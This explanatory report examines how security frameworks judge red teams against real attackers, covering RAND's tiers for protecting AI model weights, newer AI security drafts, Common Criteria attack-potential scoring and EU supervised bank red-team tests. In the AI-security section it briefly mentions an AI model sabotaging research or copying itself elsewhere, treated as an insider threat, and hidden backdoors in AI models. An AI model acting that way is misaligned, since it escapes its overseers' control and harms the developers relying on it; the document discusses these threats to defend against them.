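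A level consists of a goal and a list of measures, and a company can complete the list without reaching the goal. An auditor can check whether the company has installed the SL3 measures, but it takes a red team to test whether they would stop an OC3 operation. When a company describes itself as "SL3", readers should ask whether it means that it has installed the measures or that it can stop such an operation.

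RAND describes the lists as estimated minimum requirements, offered for information and not as a standard. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the relevant attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the leading states. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably require help from the national security community.

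The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and disputed details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Testing a system with SL3 defences against a team of proven OC5 strength would provide good evidence on this question.

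### What the test team has to be

The demands on testers rise with the level, and each level keeps the requirements of those below it:

| Level | Attacker to withstand | Testing that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | The company's own security team looks for weaknesses at least once a year |
| SL2 | OC2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and carries out a penetration test |
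| SL3 | OC3 | An elite external red team attacks with substantial funding, access to design and code, and employee credentials; penetration testing is continuous and includes buildings |
| SL4 | OC4 | The external red team has a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services; other tests try to get the weights out from inside |
| SL5 | OC5 | A dedicated team searches for new zero-days and other vulnerabilities relevant to the system |

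RAND first requires a match at SL3, where it asks for a team that "can effectively simulate an actor with the relevant capabilities". It suggests looking for a proven record of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, knowledge of how advanced attackers work, and often experience at places such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days. Such a background is good evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of persistence or the ability to recruit an insider.

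The testers' access makes up for some of the difference. At SL3, they receive the design and code, along with employee credentials that let them act as insiders. They can also request any other access or information they need to test another part of the system. RAND does not say how much of an attacker's time this help replaces.

The rule on independent layers of security has a similar effect. From SL3 upwards, the company must maintain several layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Reviewers and red teams test every layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the review. This should make a failed attack more informative, because a team that can't break the first layer still gets to try the rest.

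RAND does not say how much "substantial funding" is, or how to decide whether a team is equivalent to the attacker it represents. It does give numbers for other requirements. At SL3, the security team must have at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger, and at SL4 it must have about 100 people. RAND also limits how many people may copy the weights and how quickly data may leave the systems that hold them. There are reasons to be less exact about a red team, since a high price doesn't guarantee skill and a team with the source code may need less money. But as the requirement is written, one company could spend $100,000 on its SL3 red team and another $5 million, and both could report that they had met it.

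At OC3, a company could plausibly hire a red team that matches the attackers, at least the outside ones. Ten experienced professionals working for several months, for up to $1 million, is an ordinary contract for a large AI company. OC4 is harder to match because its definition includes legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, which a private testing firm generally can't obtain lawfully. A team with long experience of foreign intelligence services may know how those services would use such powers, but it still has to work without the powers or have someone give it the results.

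The testing requirements also grow more slowly than the attacker's resources. Between OC4 and OC5, the staff increases tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. RAND adds a dedicated search for vulnerabilities to the tests at SL5, but does not ask for a larger, better-funded or more experienced outside team than at SL4. Finding zero-days before a state does is valuable, and any serious imitation of OC5 has to include them. But an OC5 operation might, over several years, combine a zero-day with a planted employee and a break-in, and a search for software flaws does not test whether the defences would withstand that combination.

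### How later frameworks have used the tiers

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged and used them to examine how to protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. It drew on a workshop in May 2025 and related work with 20 experts, and identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier study. It called the levels for these insights ISL1 to ISL5 and renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time, so a claim to have reached "level 4" is incomplete unless the company names the asset.

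The change of target affects which skills a red team needs. Weights are enormous files that a company can secure on a few servers, but someone may be able to reveal an important technique in a few sentences at a conference. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and approaches through former employees. They were most concerned about human intelligence, the collection of secrets through people. A team of excellent hackers might match an attacker who wants the weights but be a poor match for one of the same tier who wants a training method.

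The experts also disagreed about physical attacks, roughly along professional lines. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Testers from these professions presumably differ in the same way, so a team drawn from only one of them may overlook attack routes that the other would try first.

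The SL5 Task Force, a separate non-profit effort that includes government specialists and security engineers from AI companies, has begun to write a standard for the top tier. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), repeats the OC5 figures of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft's main case is a company close to automating AI research entirely, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage.

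The draft keeps the same attacker but broadens what the defences must protect. RAND considered only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues add research secrets, the data that goes into a model and the model's outputs. They also want to prevent tampering and disruption, not just theft. They count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider, but leave specific defences against this to later versions. If a red team tried and failed to steal the weights, that could support a claim to SL5 in RAND's sense, but much of the newer definition would remain untested.

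The draft's goal is also slightly more ambitious than RAND's. RAND spoke of thwarting "most" top-priority operations, while the draft describes a system that could plausibly thwart them, without the "most". No company is close to being able to test the difference. The SL5 Task Force states on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5.

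### A specification that nobody has written

The newer documents are more specific about where to test than about who should do it. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for independent assessments and red-team exercises for every compartment, meaning each group of secrets and the people and systems allowed to handle them. This is demanding, because a team that fails to enter one compartment has shown little about the next, which may have different staff and different mistakes. The insight levels build on those for weights, so the earlier, vague demand for an elite external team with substantial funding still applies.

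The draft SL5 standard adapts ten parts of NIST's general catalogue of security controls, but not the part on security assessment, where NIST places penetration tests and red-team exercises. The draft's guidance on testing concerns components. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to check hardware for counterfeits and verify where parts came from, and companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example to confirm that a chip will not run unsigned code. Such tests are necessary against an attacker who can tamper with a supply chain, but they cannot show whether 1,000 capable people would find a way round the finished system.

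The omission follows from the scope of the first version, which Thiergart and colleagues limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. They acknowledge that SL5 needs many other controls. A company could leave hiring a red team until near the end only if an existing team could stand in for an OC5 operation. Otherwise, somebody would have to recruit a team, fund it and give it years to develop its own methods, so the test team would also belong on the list of things to start early.

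Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who helped devise the original tiers in the 2024 study, now say that the specification for such teams is still missing. They also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields. These participants ranked creating specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, although it was not among the ten most important priorities. The specifications would set standards for "adversary-calibrated" tests of AI systems and the infrastructure around them.

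Several of the authors, including Lahav, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers. Gekker and colleagues disclose that the recommendation could expand Irregular's market and that its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with this conflict in mind. The conflict is a reason to treat the high ranking with some caution. It casts less doubt on the claim that the 2024 requirements lack a measure of equivalence, since anyone can read them and check.

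Such a specification would also have to cover skills that few teams combine. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, notes that traditional red teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but usually lack expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. Specialists in machine-learning security, in turn, may not know how a state runs an operation. The paper proposes that the US government fund periodic exercises against leading AI companies, run by the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. A government team could bring both kinds of specialist together and would know more than any private firm about what states can do. But the public might learn little if the results stayed classified, as DOT&E's detailed findings do.

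## How product certification scores the effort of an attack

Product certifiers, unlike RAND, have a published rule for weighing an attacker's skill against time and other resources. They give each factor points and add them up. They work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, network equipment and office printers. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*, accredited laboratories test products against security specifications, and member countries recognise one another's certificates. In the scheme, the effort an attack needs is called attack potential, and few other public schemes put numbers on it.

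The points appear in Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), or CEM, which ISO publishes as ISO/IEC 18045. In May 2026, ISO (2026) issued a new edition that makes the annex on vulnerability assessment binding instead of informational. The values below come from the 2022 edition, which Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists along with corrections that evaluators must apply.

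### Levels and points

Each evaluation has a security target, a document that sets out which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, what they must protect and what the vendor assumes about their surroundings. It also names a level of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The level determines how strong an attacker the product should resist and how thoroughly the evaluator has to look for weaknesses:

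| Level | Attack potential to resist | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Searches public information |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Also analyses the product's documents, without a set method |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | Concentrates on areas of concern, such as a needlessly complex interface |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Works through all the design evidence by a method chosen in advance |
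| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Makes the same methodical search, assuming a stronger attacker |

From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search of public information has to include conference papers and university theses. At every level, the evaluator then attacks the product in the role of an attacker with the stated potential. If an attack works, the evaluator estimates what an attacker would need to discover it and carry it out:

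| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
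| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Developers share "restricted" knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. If the attacker can't get that much access or that many copies, the attack does not count as exploitable.

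The table implicitly equates different kinds of effort. Needing an expert instead of a proficient attacker adds three points, the same as needing two months instead of one. The CEM acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It counts motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points, because motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack. An attacker's persistence therefore affects the score mainly through elapsed time.

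The CEM works through the example of a system whose users log in with a number of four to six digits. The system rejects repeated digits and simple runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case a user chooses only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. On average an attacker would need half of these, or 2,513 guesses. The system's limit on failed attempts allows 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge could do this within days, and the CEM gives the attack a total of 1 point.

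Even this simple case leaves room for judgement. The 42 hours account for one point, because they fall between a day and a week. The CEM describes the attacker's access as "easy", which would add a second point, so the total of 1 is correct only if access counts as unlimited. The extra point makes no difference here, but it could near one of the boundaries between classes:

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Highest level the product can meet |
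|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.5 |

The CEM gives the example of a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 but is broken by an attack rated at 21 points. The attack requires high potential, but the product still fails because AVA_VAN.5 means resistance to attackers with that potential.

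### A different scale for smart cards

Smart cards have their own scale. In Europe it belongs to EUCC, a certification scheme that builds on the Common Criteria. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) describe EUCC as the first cybersecurity certification scheme that the European Union adopted. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the points in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), and has listed this version as the applicable one since December 2025.

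Smart card evaluators score two phases of an attack, identification and exploitation, and add the scores. Identification is the work of developing the attack, showing that it succeeds and writing instructions for it. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another card with those instructions. Card issuers need to know how hard each phase is, since an attack that took experts months to develop may be easy to repeat once somebody has published a script.

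The boundaries also differ. On the smart-card scale, a product counts as resistant to high attack potential only if every successful attack scores at least 31. A product whose easiest successful attack scores 26 is resistant to high potential on the general scale but only to moderate potential on the smart-card scale. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which table the evaluator used. The standards group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) is drafting another table for image recognition based on deep learning.

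### How a failed attack becomes a claim about attackers

If an evaluator finds no successful attack that scores below 25 points on the general scale, the product can pass at AVA_VAN.5. The result is then used to describe the kind of attacker the product can resist. For example, CENELEC's draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) associates AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 with attackers who have "significant resources and skills".

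The evaluator knows only that every successful attack the laboratory found takes a lot of effort, but the certificate implies that no attacker of the stated class has an easier one. As with a red team's failure, the reliability of this conclusion depends on the testers' skill. The points can't measure that skill, because an attack that the laboratory missed has no score.

A product may also pass with weaknesses that the laboratory found but considered too difficult for the attacker in question to exploit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators need not test whether attacks above the claimed potential would work.

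The score reflects how long an attack would take a real attacker, but the laboratory does not have to work for that long. ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, and thinks an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. An evaluator who has done part of an attack may estimate the rest, but has to support any estimate of more than four months with measurements or analysis.

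Evaluators also get help that attackers lack. They may receive "open samples", which are chips that let them run their own test software or bypass some protections, or samples whose secret keys they know. When an attack relies on such a sample, the evaluator scores the attack twice. For the first score, the evaluator estimates the effort the attack would take without the sample. For the second, the evaluator counts the effort actually spent and adds 0, 2, 5 or 9 points for the sample, depending on how closely the developer guards it. The evaluator normally uses the lower score, but should analyse the attack further if the two differ widely. If the attack would be impractical without the sample, the evaluator may be able to disregard the attack.

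Unlike RAND's requirements for red teams, this rule assigns a number to inside help, at least for one kind of help and one kind of product. It also requires the evaluator to describe how an attacker would manage without the sample, so others can dispute the answer.

However, the word "high" can mislead. On the general scale, an attack that takes more than six months earns 19 points, and needing an expert adds 6, for a total of 25. AVA_VAN.5 therefore doesn't cover an attack that would take an expert more than six months, whereas operations in RAND's top tier can last for years. The smart-card scale gives time less weight, but neither scale ties "high" to a headcount or budget. To use an AVA_VAN.5 certificate to support a claim about a particular state agency, a vendor needs separate evidence of what that agency can do.

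### Licensed laboratories and paying vendors

Because so much depends on the laboratory, EUCC restricts who may do the work. Every laboratory needs accreditation, and those evaluating products at the "high" assurance level, which covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, also need authorisation from a national authority. ENISA notes that authorisation covers the laboratory's competence and its ability to protect the confidential design information that developers must give it.

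According to a 2012 presentation at the smart-card conference CARDIS, laboratories also had to qualify for a technical domain and then keep their skills close to the state of the art. A certification body oversees each evaluation. The Common Criteria methodology lets each national scheme decide how to do this, and the scheme may have evaluators present their findings or may repeat some of their work itself. These checks apply to the laboratory and its work, unlike the certificates that individual testers hold. They are good evidence of competence but do not measure how often a laboratory misses an attack.

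The most obvious conflict of interest is that developers hire the laboratories. *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish evaluator Combitech, includes 2026 certificates for office machines, with Kyocera as both developer and sponsor. A laboratory that depends on such customers has a commercial reason not to become known as the strictest.

The scheme's main safeguard against this is the certification body, because the vendor can't get a certificate from the laboratory alone. ENISA's figure of three person-months also makes it harder to win customers with a cheap, superficial test, because a laboratory that wants to do much less work has to explain why. Neither measure removes the incentive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises against judging risk by an evaluation alone, and suggests also considering the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

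### Disputed scores and unknown attacks

Two competent evaluators could score the same attack differently, and the CEM lets them choose values between those in its table. EUCC's smart-card guidance narrows the range of likely scores. Equipment is generally standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised if it costs up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. An expert must be able to adapt or invent attacks, while a proficient attacker can follow detailed instructions. Evaluators must also rate the effort an outsider would need, so they can't rate an attack as easy because of a tool that exists only inside the laboratory.

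They then have to justify their values in writing, and the developer can challenge them. If the parties can't agree, the certification body decides. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but the developer gains if an attack looks more difficult, and nobody in the discussion represents the customers who would suffer if it is easier than it looks.

Complicated rules are another source of inconsistency. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF) complained in its *Liaison Statement* (2026) that the 263 pages of corrections made the 2022 texts hard to apply. It wanted ISO to publish the revised editions as soon as possible, and ISO published them two months later.

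Better scoring does not help with attacks that nobody has thought of. Smart card evaluators have to consider a catalogue of known attack methods, and certification bodies hold more detailed descriptions that are not in the public guidance. ENISA emphasises that the catalogue is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks. But three months is a short time for original research, particularly when evaluators must also work through the known methods. Researchers have broken some chips after they were certified.

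The scheme deals with new attacks partly by lowering their scores over time. When a laboratory invents an attack, the time and expertise spent developing it count towards the score. The certification body sets a date from which those points no longer count, because other attackers could know the method by then, and EUCC then applies that date generally. The same attack on the same chip can therefore score less a few years later, and in the worst case the product no longer meets its level.

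A certificate is therefore strongest as evidence about attackers at the time of the evaluation. According to the industry association Eurosmart (2022), manufacturers renew certificates several times during a product's life, and the draft EUCC rules included a procedure for reassessing a product after someone finds a flaw. Sweden's certification body also wants evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed before the final report is ready. These measures keep a certificate up to date with published attacks, but they can't account for a method that an intelligence agency keeps secret.

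### From a product to an organisation

A certificate may not cover the whole product, because the security target defines what the laboratory examines and the vendor may leave parts of the product out of it. In a webinar on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2025) pointed out that the law applies to the full product throughout its life, while an EUCC evaluation may have covered only a subset. Manufacturers have to close this gap with a new or updated security target or protection profile (a standard set of requirements for a type of product) before they can rely on the certificate for a presumption that the product complies.

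The assumptions in a security target also exclude some attackers. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) reproduces a definition under which administrators are typically assumed to always follow the rules. The vulnerability analysis also leaves out weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms, though evaluators check whether the developer implemented them correctly. These limits are reasonable for a component, but an organisation that fears a state may be most concerned about a bribed administrator.

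Much of the scoring makes sense only for a product. An attacker can buy 30 smart cards and destroy them one at a time without anybody noticing, so the number of cards is a fair measure of effort. An attacker inside a company's network has only one target and may lose access after a single mistake. The general scale accounts for the risk of detection in its "window of opportunity" factor, but it has no factor for how well the defenders are staffed or how quickly they respond.

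An organisation also has many more ways in than a product does, and they change whenever somebody installs software or hires a supplier. The CEM warns that weaknesses which are hard to exploit separately may deserve a lower score in combination. Evaluators can look for such combinations in a chip because they have its design, but no one has a complete design of a bank with its staff, suppliers and old servers. A high score for one component also does not make that component harder to bypass. A bank that issues AVA_VAN.5 cards has good evidence that its cards are hard to copy, but little evidence about whether an intruder could use the bank's own systems to issue a valid one.

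## How financial regulators supervise threat-led tests

Attacking a bank is the most direct way to find out whether an intruder could misuse its systems. In the European Union, financial regulators require the largest institutions to let a red team attack their live systems, and they supervise the test from the choice of attacker to the final certificate. EU law calls this a threat-led penetration test (TLPT), though it is closer to a red-team exercise than to an ordinary penetration test.

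The obligation to run threat-led tests comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details. It covers systemically important banks, clearing houses, central securities depositories and the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers, unless the authority finds that a test is not justified. The European Central Bank (ECB) gives practical instructions in TIBER-EU, a framework it first published in 2018. The current version, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), follows the regulation's process but is not binding, and organisations can also use it for voluntary tests. Under DORA, tests normally take place at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which covers the large banks that the ECB supervises directly.

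### Who does and who approves each step

A small control team inside the bank manages the test. It hires an intelligence provider to work out who might attack the bank and how, and testers to carry out the attacks. The authority appoints a test manager and at least one deputy to follow the test. The ECB is the authority for the large banks it supervises, though it may assign a test to a team at a national regulator or central bank. The bank's defenders should know nothing about the test until it is over.

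The bank and its contractors do most of the work, and the authority approves the documents that determine what kind of test it will be:

| Step | Who does it | Who approves it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project plan and code name | Head of the control team | Authority | Within 3 months of the authority's notice |
| Scope | Control team | The bank's management body, then the authority | Within 6 months of the notice |
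| Hiring | Control team | Authority can block providers that do not meet the requirements | Before testing begins |
| Threat-intelligence report | Intelligence provider; the head of the control team chooses the scenarios | Authority | Usually 4 to 6 weeks |
| Test plan | Testers | Control team and authority | Usually 2 to 3 weeks |
| Active testing | Testers | Control team and authority approve changes to the plan | At least 12 weeks |
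| Reports on the attack and the defence | Testers, then defenders | Authority checks that they are complete | Within 4 and 10 weeks of the end of active testing |
| Replay and joint exercise | Testers and defenders | Nobody | Within 10 weeks of the end of active testing |
| Summary and remediation plan | Bank | Authority | Within 8 weeks of the authority's check |
| Attestation | Authority | Nobody | At the end |

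The estimates in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) add up to 60 to 63 weeks, so a minimum-length attack takes about a fifth of that time.

The scope document lists the bank's critical or important functions, such as taking deposits. These are functions whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The ECB suggests testing no more than about ten at once. For each system that supports a chosen function, the control team sets at least one "flag", a goal such as reading or altering the system's data. The testers may use any of the bank's IT infrastructure to reach a flag, so they can enter through a neglected server that nobody considers critical. If a supplier runs part of that infrastructure, the ECB recommends a contract that allows testing there. The Pentagon had no such contract with its cloud vendors in 2021.

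During active testing, the testers report to the control team and the authority at least once a week. The testers don't have to follow the plan step by step, and the ECB expects them to find another route when they meet an obstacle, as an advanced attacker would. After the test, the control team tells the defenders what has happened. Testers and defenders write separate reports and then replay the attack together. The ECB wants them to discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources. This discussion is the closest the process comes to assessing how a stronger attacker would have fared, but it relies only on the participants' opinions.

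The testers and defenders also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, on the weaknesses found during the test and, where relevant, on anything the testers could not try during the attack. The bank then writes a remediation plan, which must give the root cause of each finding, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of leaving the problem alone.

### Choosing the attacker

TIBER-EU's stated aim is to provide assurance against "technically competent, resourced and persistent adversary attacks". This is very close to asking that the red team match the adversary's knowledge, resources and persistence. The threat-intelligence report is the first place to check for such a match.

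The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) asks the threat intelligence provider to rank attackers by their intent and capability to attack the bank. The provider has to back its analysis of each attacker's motives with evidence, link the attacker to particular functions, and explain why it has left others out. One sample analysis describes an invented state group that disabled a neighbouring country's payment processor for two weeks and has since received orders to look for a way into European payment institutions. In another, criminal gangs want to steal money through the payment system, while a state group wants to spy on its opponents through the bank's customer data.

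Most of this guidance is about intent. For capability, the provider should consider how sophisticated an attacker's methods are, how quickly it adapts, how directly it pursues its goal and how well it knows the financial sector. These criteria are sensible but, unlike RAND's tiers, they do not include an estimate of staff or budget. The European Commission requires scenarios for the attackers with the highest "threat severity scores", yet neither the regulation nor the ECB's guidance sets a scale for those scores. Two providers could therefore rank the same attackers differently and both follow the rules. The regulation also lets a provider describe a generic class of attacker instead of a specific group, so a completed TLPT may not involve a named threat actor.

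The provider then proposes scenarios, generally at least six, that together cover every function in scope. The head of the control team chooses at least three. At least one scenario in the report must threaten the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one the confidentiality of information. The authority comments on the choice and later approves the report that contains it.

One criterion for choosing a scenario is whether the testers think they can carry it out. This is sensible because an impossible scenario would waste the test, but it also means that the testers' abilities influence which attackers they have to imitate. If the highest-ranked attacker relies on methods the team lacks, the bank may choose an easier scenario, and the team will look like a better match than it would have been for that attacker. Anyone judging the match should therefore look at the scenarios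 the bank rejected as well as those it chose.

The authority can improve the choice of attackers by supplying its own report on threats to the country's financial sector. The ECB suggests that a national intelligence agency review this report if possible. An agency may know about operations that never became public, so its review could fill some of the gaps in ATT&CK. But both the report and the review are optional.

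### Comparing the testers with the attacker

The test plan must name the attacker in each scenario and describe its motives, its goals and the route the testers expect to take. It also lists permitted and forbidden methods. The control team and the authority approve the plan if it is complete and the test will be effective. The rules don't require them to decide whether the testers are as capable as the attacker in the plan.

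They do check the testers' skills in other ways. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) asks the team to list its members' experience and show that their skills fit the scope. For example, a team that will mostly attack mainframes should preferably have worked with them before. This compares the testers with the target, but showing a match requires comparing them with the attacker. The authority also checks outside testers against minimum requirements for experience, but these are the same whether the scenario features a small criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

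The regulation normally requires an outside team to have at least a manager and two testers, compared with ten people in RAND's OC3 and 100 in its OC4. A bank could therefore meet every requirement with a team far smaller than the group it is supposed to represent. However, the bank can hire a larger team, and a highly skilled team of three with inside information may achieve more than ten mediocre criminals.

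According to the ECB, testers also commonly combine several attackers in one scenario when the attackers have similar aims, because this gives the testers more methods to choose from. Combining them probably makes the test harder and more useful to the bank. But if the testers fail, the result is evidence about a composite attacker, so the bank would need to be careful about claiming that it had withstood any one of the attackers.

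### How leg-ups work

A leg-up is help that the control team gives to testers who cannot get further on their own, such as a login or a description of the internal network. The ECB explains that testers may lack knowledge that real attackers would have, because attackers ignore the legal and ethical limits on testers and may have months to prepare. The ECB also lets the bank give its contractors background information from the start, if an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and without those limits.

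Karger and Schell used the same argument to defend their knowledge of Multics, and it is reasonable. But applying it takes judgement, and the rules for TLPTs have no equivalent of the points that Common Criteria evaluators add for inside help.

The testers describe likely leg-ups, or help from the control team, in the plan before they attack. For each one they state what it consists of, who will grant it and by when, and how to request it. Both the control team and the authority must approve any additions or changes. A leg-up should not take the testers straight to a flag or switch off security controls. The testers' report and the bank's summary both list the leg-ups the testers received.

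That list is easy to misread, because testers may get a leg-up either when they are short of time or when the defences have worked. Suppose they try for five weeks to trick bank staff into giving them access, and fail. The control team then gives them an ordinary employee's account, and three weeks later they reach the payment system. The test has shown that an attacker with such an account could do the same. Someone still has to judge whether the attacker in the scenario would have obtained the account, and the bank can fairly point out that its outer defences held for five weeks.

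It would have been more reassuring if the testers had failed even with the account, because that result would have covered the inner defences too. The required reports do not have to explain why each leg-up was given, but the testers must record the routes that failed, so a careful reader can often work out the reason.

### When the bank's own staff are the testers

DORA allows some institutions to use internal testers with the authority's approval. The European Commission requires the institution to have a written policy for managing them that covers how it assesses their competence and conflicts of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the institution, or for an IT service company in its group, for the previous 12 months. The institution must also give the testers sufficient resources and ensure that the test does not weaken its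 normal defences.

At least every third test must use external testers. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal, so it does not satisfy this rule. The large banks that the ECB supervises must always use external testers, and every test must use an external intelligence provider.

The ECB acknowledges that internal testers are a poor substitute for an outside attacker in one important respect, because they already know what the bank can detect. That knowledge may make them a better match for a disgruntled employee. They may also miss things a newcomer would notice, because they are so used to the bank's systems and procedures. The ECB recommends that at least an experienced manager from outside join them.

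### What the attestation certifies

The document that a bank can show to other authorities at the end is the attestation. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020), the bank's board, the intelligence provider and the testing firm signed it, so the parties were largely vouching for their own test. The authority now signs it instead. In the template from the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority confirms that the bank took part and attests that "the test was conducted in accordance with the requirements" of DORA, the regulation and TIBER-EU. The attestation also gives:

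- the start and end dates, and the length of active testing in calendar days
- the functions in scope, including any that the test did not cover in the end
- any other institutions, suppliers and authorities that took part
- whether the bank used internal testers
- whether it used an exception that allows providers who do not meet all the requirements
- the documents that the authority examined

Both the regulation's list and the ECB's template cite Article 5(3) for the exception, but the exception is in Article 7(2). Article 5 of the published regulation has only two paragraphs.

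The attestation has no field for the attacker, does not state that the testers were equivalent to one, and omits leg-ups, flags and findings. TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail mark, so a bank whose testers captured every flag can receive the same attestation as a bank that stopped them at the first step. A bank that presents the attestation as proof that it can keep out a state agency is claiming something the authority has not certified.

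The documents that the authority examined contain much more, including the threat-intelligence report, which identifies the attackers, and the reports on what the testers and defenders did. Someone with access to them could form an opinion on whether the red team matched those attackers. But the reports on the attack are highly sensitive, and the ECB wants strict control over who sees them. Even for sharing results between authorities, the framework mentions only the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation.

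The dates can also mislead. The test officially runs from the authority's notice until the bank delivers its summary, so a test that appears to have lasted 14 months may have involved 12 weeks of attacks. The length of active testing is more informative, but some of that time may not have been secret. If the defenders discover the attack and the test cannot otherwise continue, the authority may let testers and defenders work together as a last resort, and this time counts towards the 12 weeks. Two attestations could therefore both give 84 days when one team worked in secret throughout and the other spent the last month cooperating with the defenders. The bank's summary has to record this cooperation, but the attestation does not.

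The authority may refuse to issue an attestation if there has been foul play, if a provider has not done its job, or if the bank has compromised the secrecy of the test. For a large bank, the ECB may also stop the test and order another. An attestation is therefore good evidence that a serious test took place under supervision, though it does little to show which attackers the bank could keep out.

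### What supervision adds

A supervised test is more independent than one a bank arranges itself. The bank still chooses and hires the testers, but the authority can block an unqualified team, send back a weak threat-intelligence report and demand changes to the plan. If one company supplies both the intelligence and the testers, the European Commission requires separate staff for the two jobs. This reduces the risk that a team will choose an attacker it is good at imitating, although the testers still advise on which scenarios are feasible.

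The test is also realistic because the bank's defenders, unlike the vendors in MITRE's evaluations, do not know it is coming. The European Commission insists on this secrecy because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual.

Shared rules make tests easier to compare. An authority in another country can accept an attested test without asking for a new one, because it knows which steps the bank had to follow. Authorities also see the results of many tests, and the ECB encourages them to analyse these results together and share anonymised lessons.

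The UK has a similar scheme, CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014. As in the EU, specialist firms gather intelligence about likely attackers and test live systems while regulators follow the work. UK regulators also publish thematic reviews that describe weaknesses common to several tests, for example in controlling access and detecting intruders, without naming the firms tested. These reviews can help other banks decide what to fix, but common weaknesses are not evidence that any particular red team was as capable as the attacker it represented.

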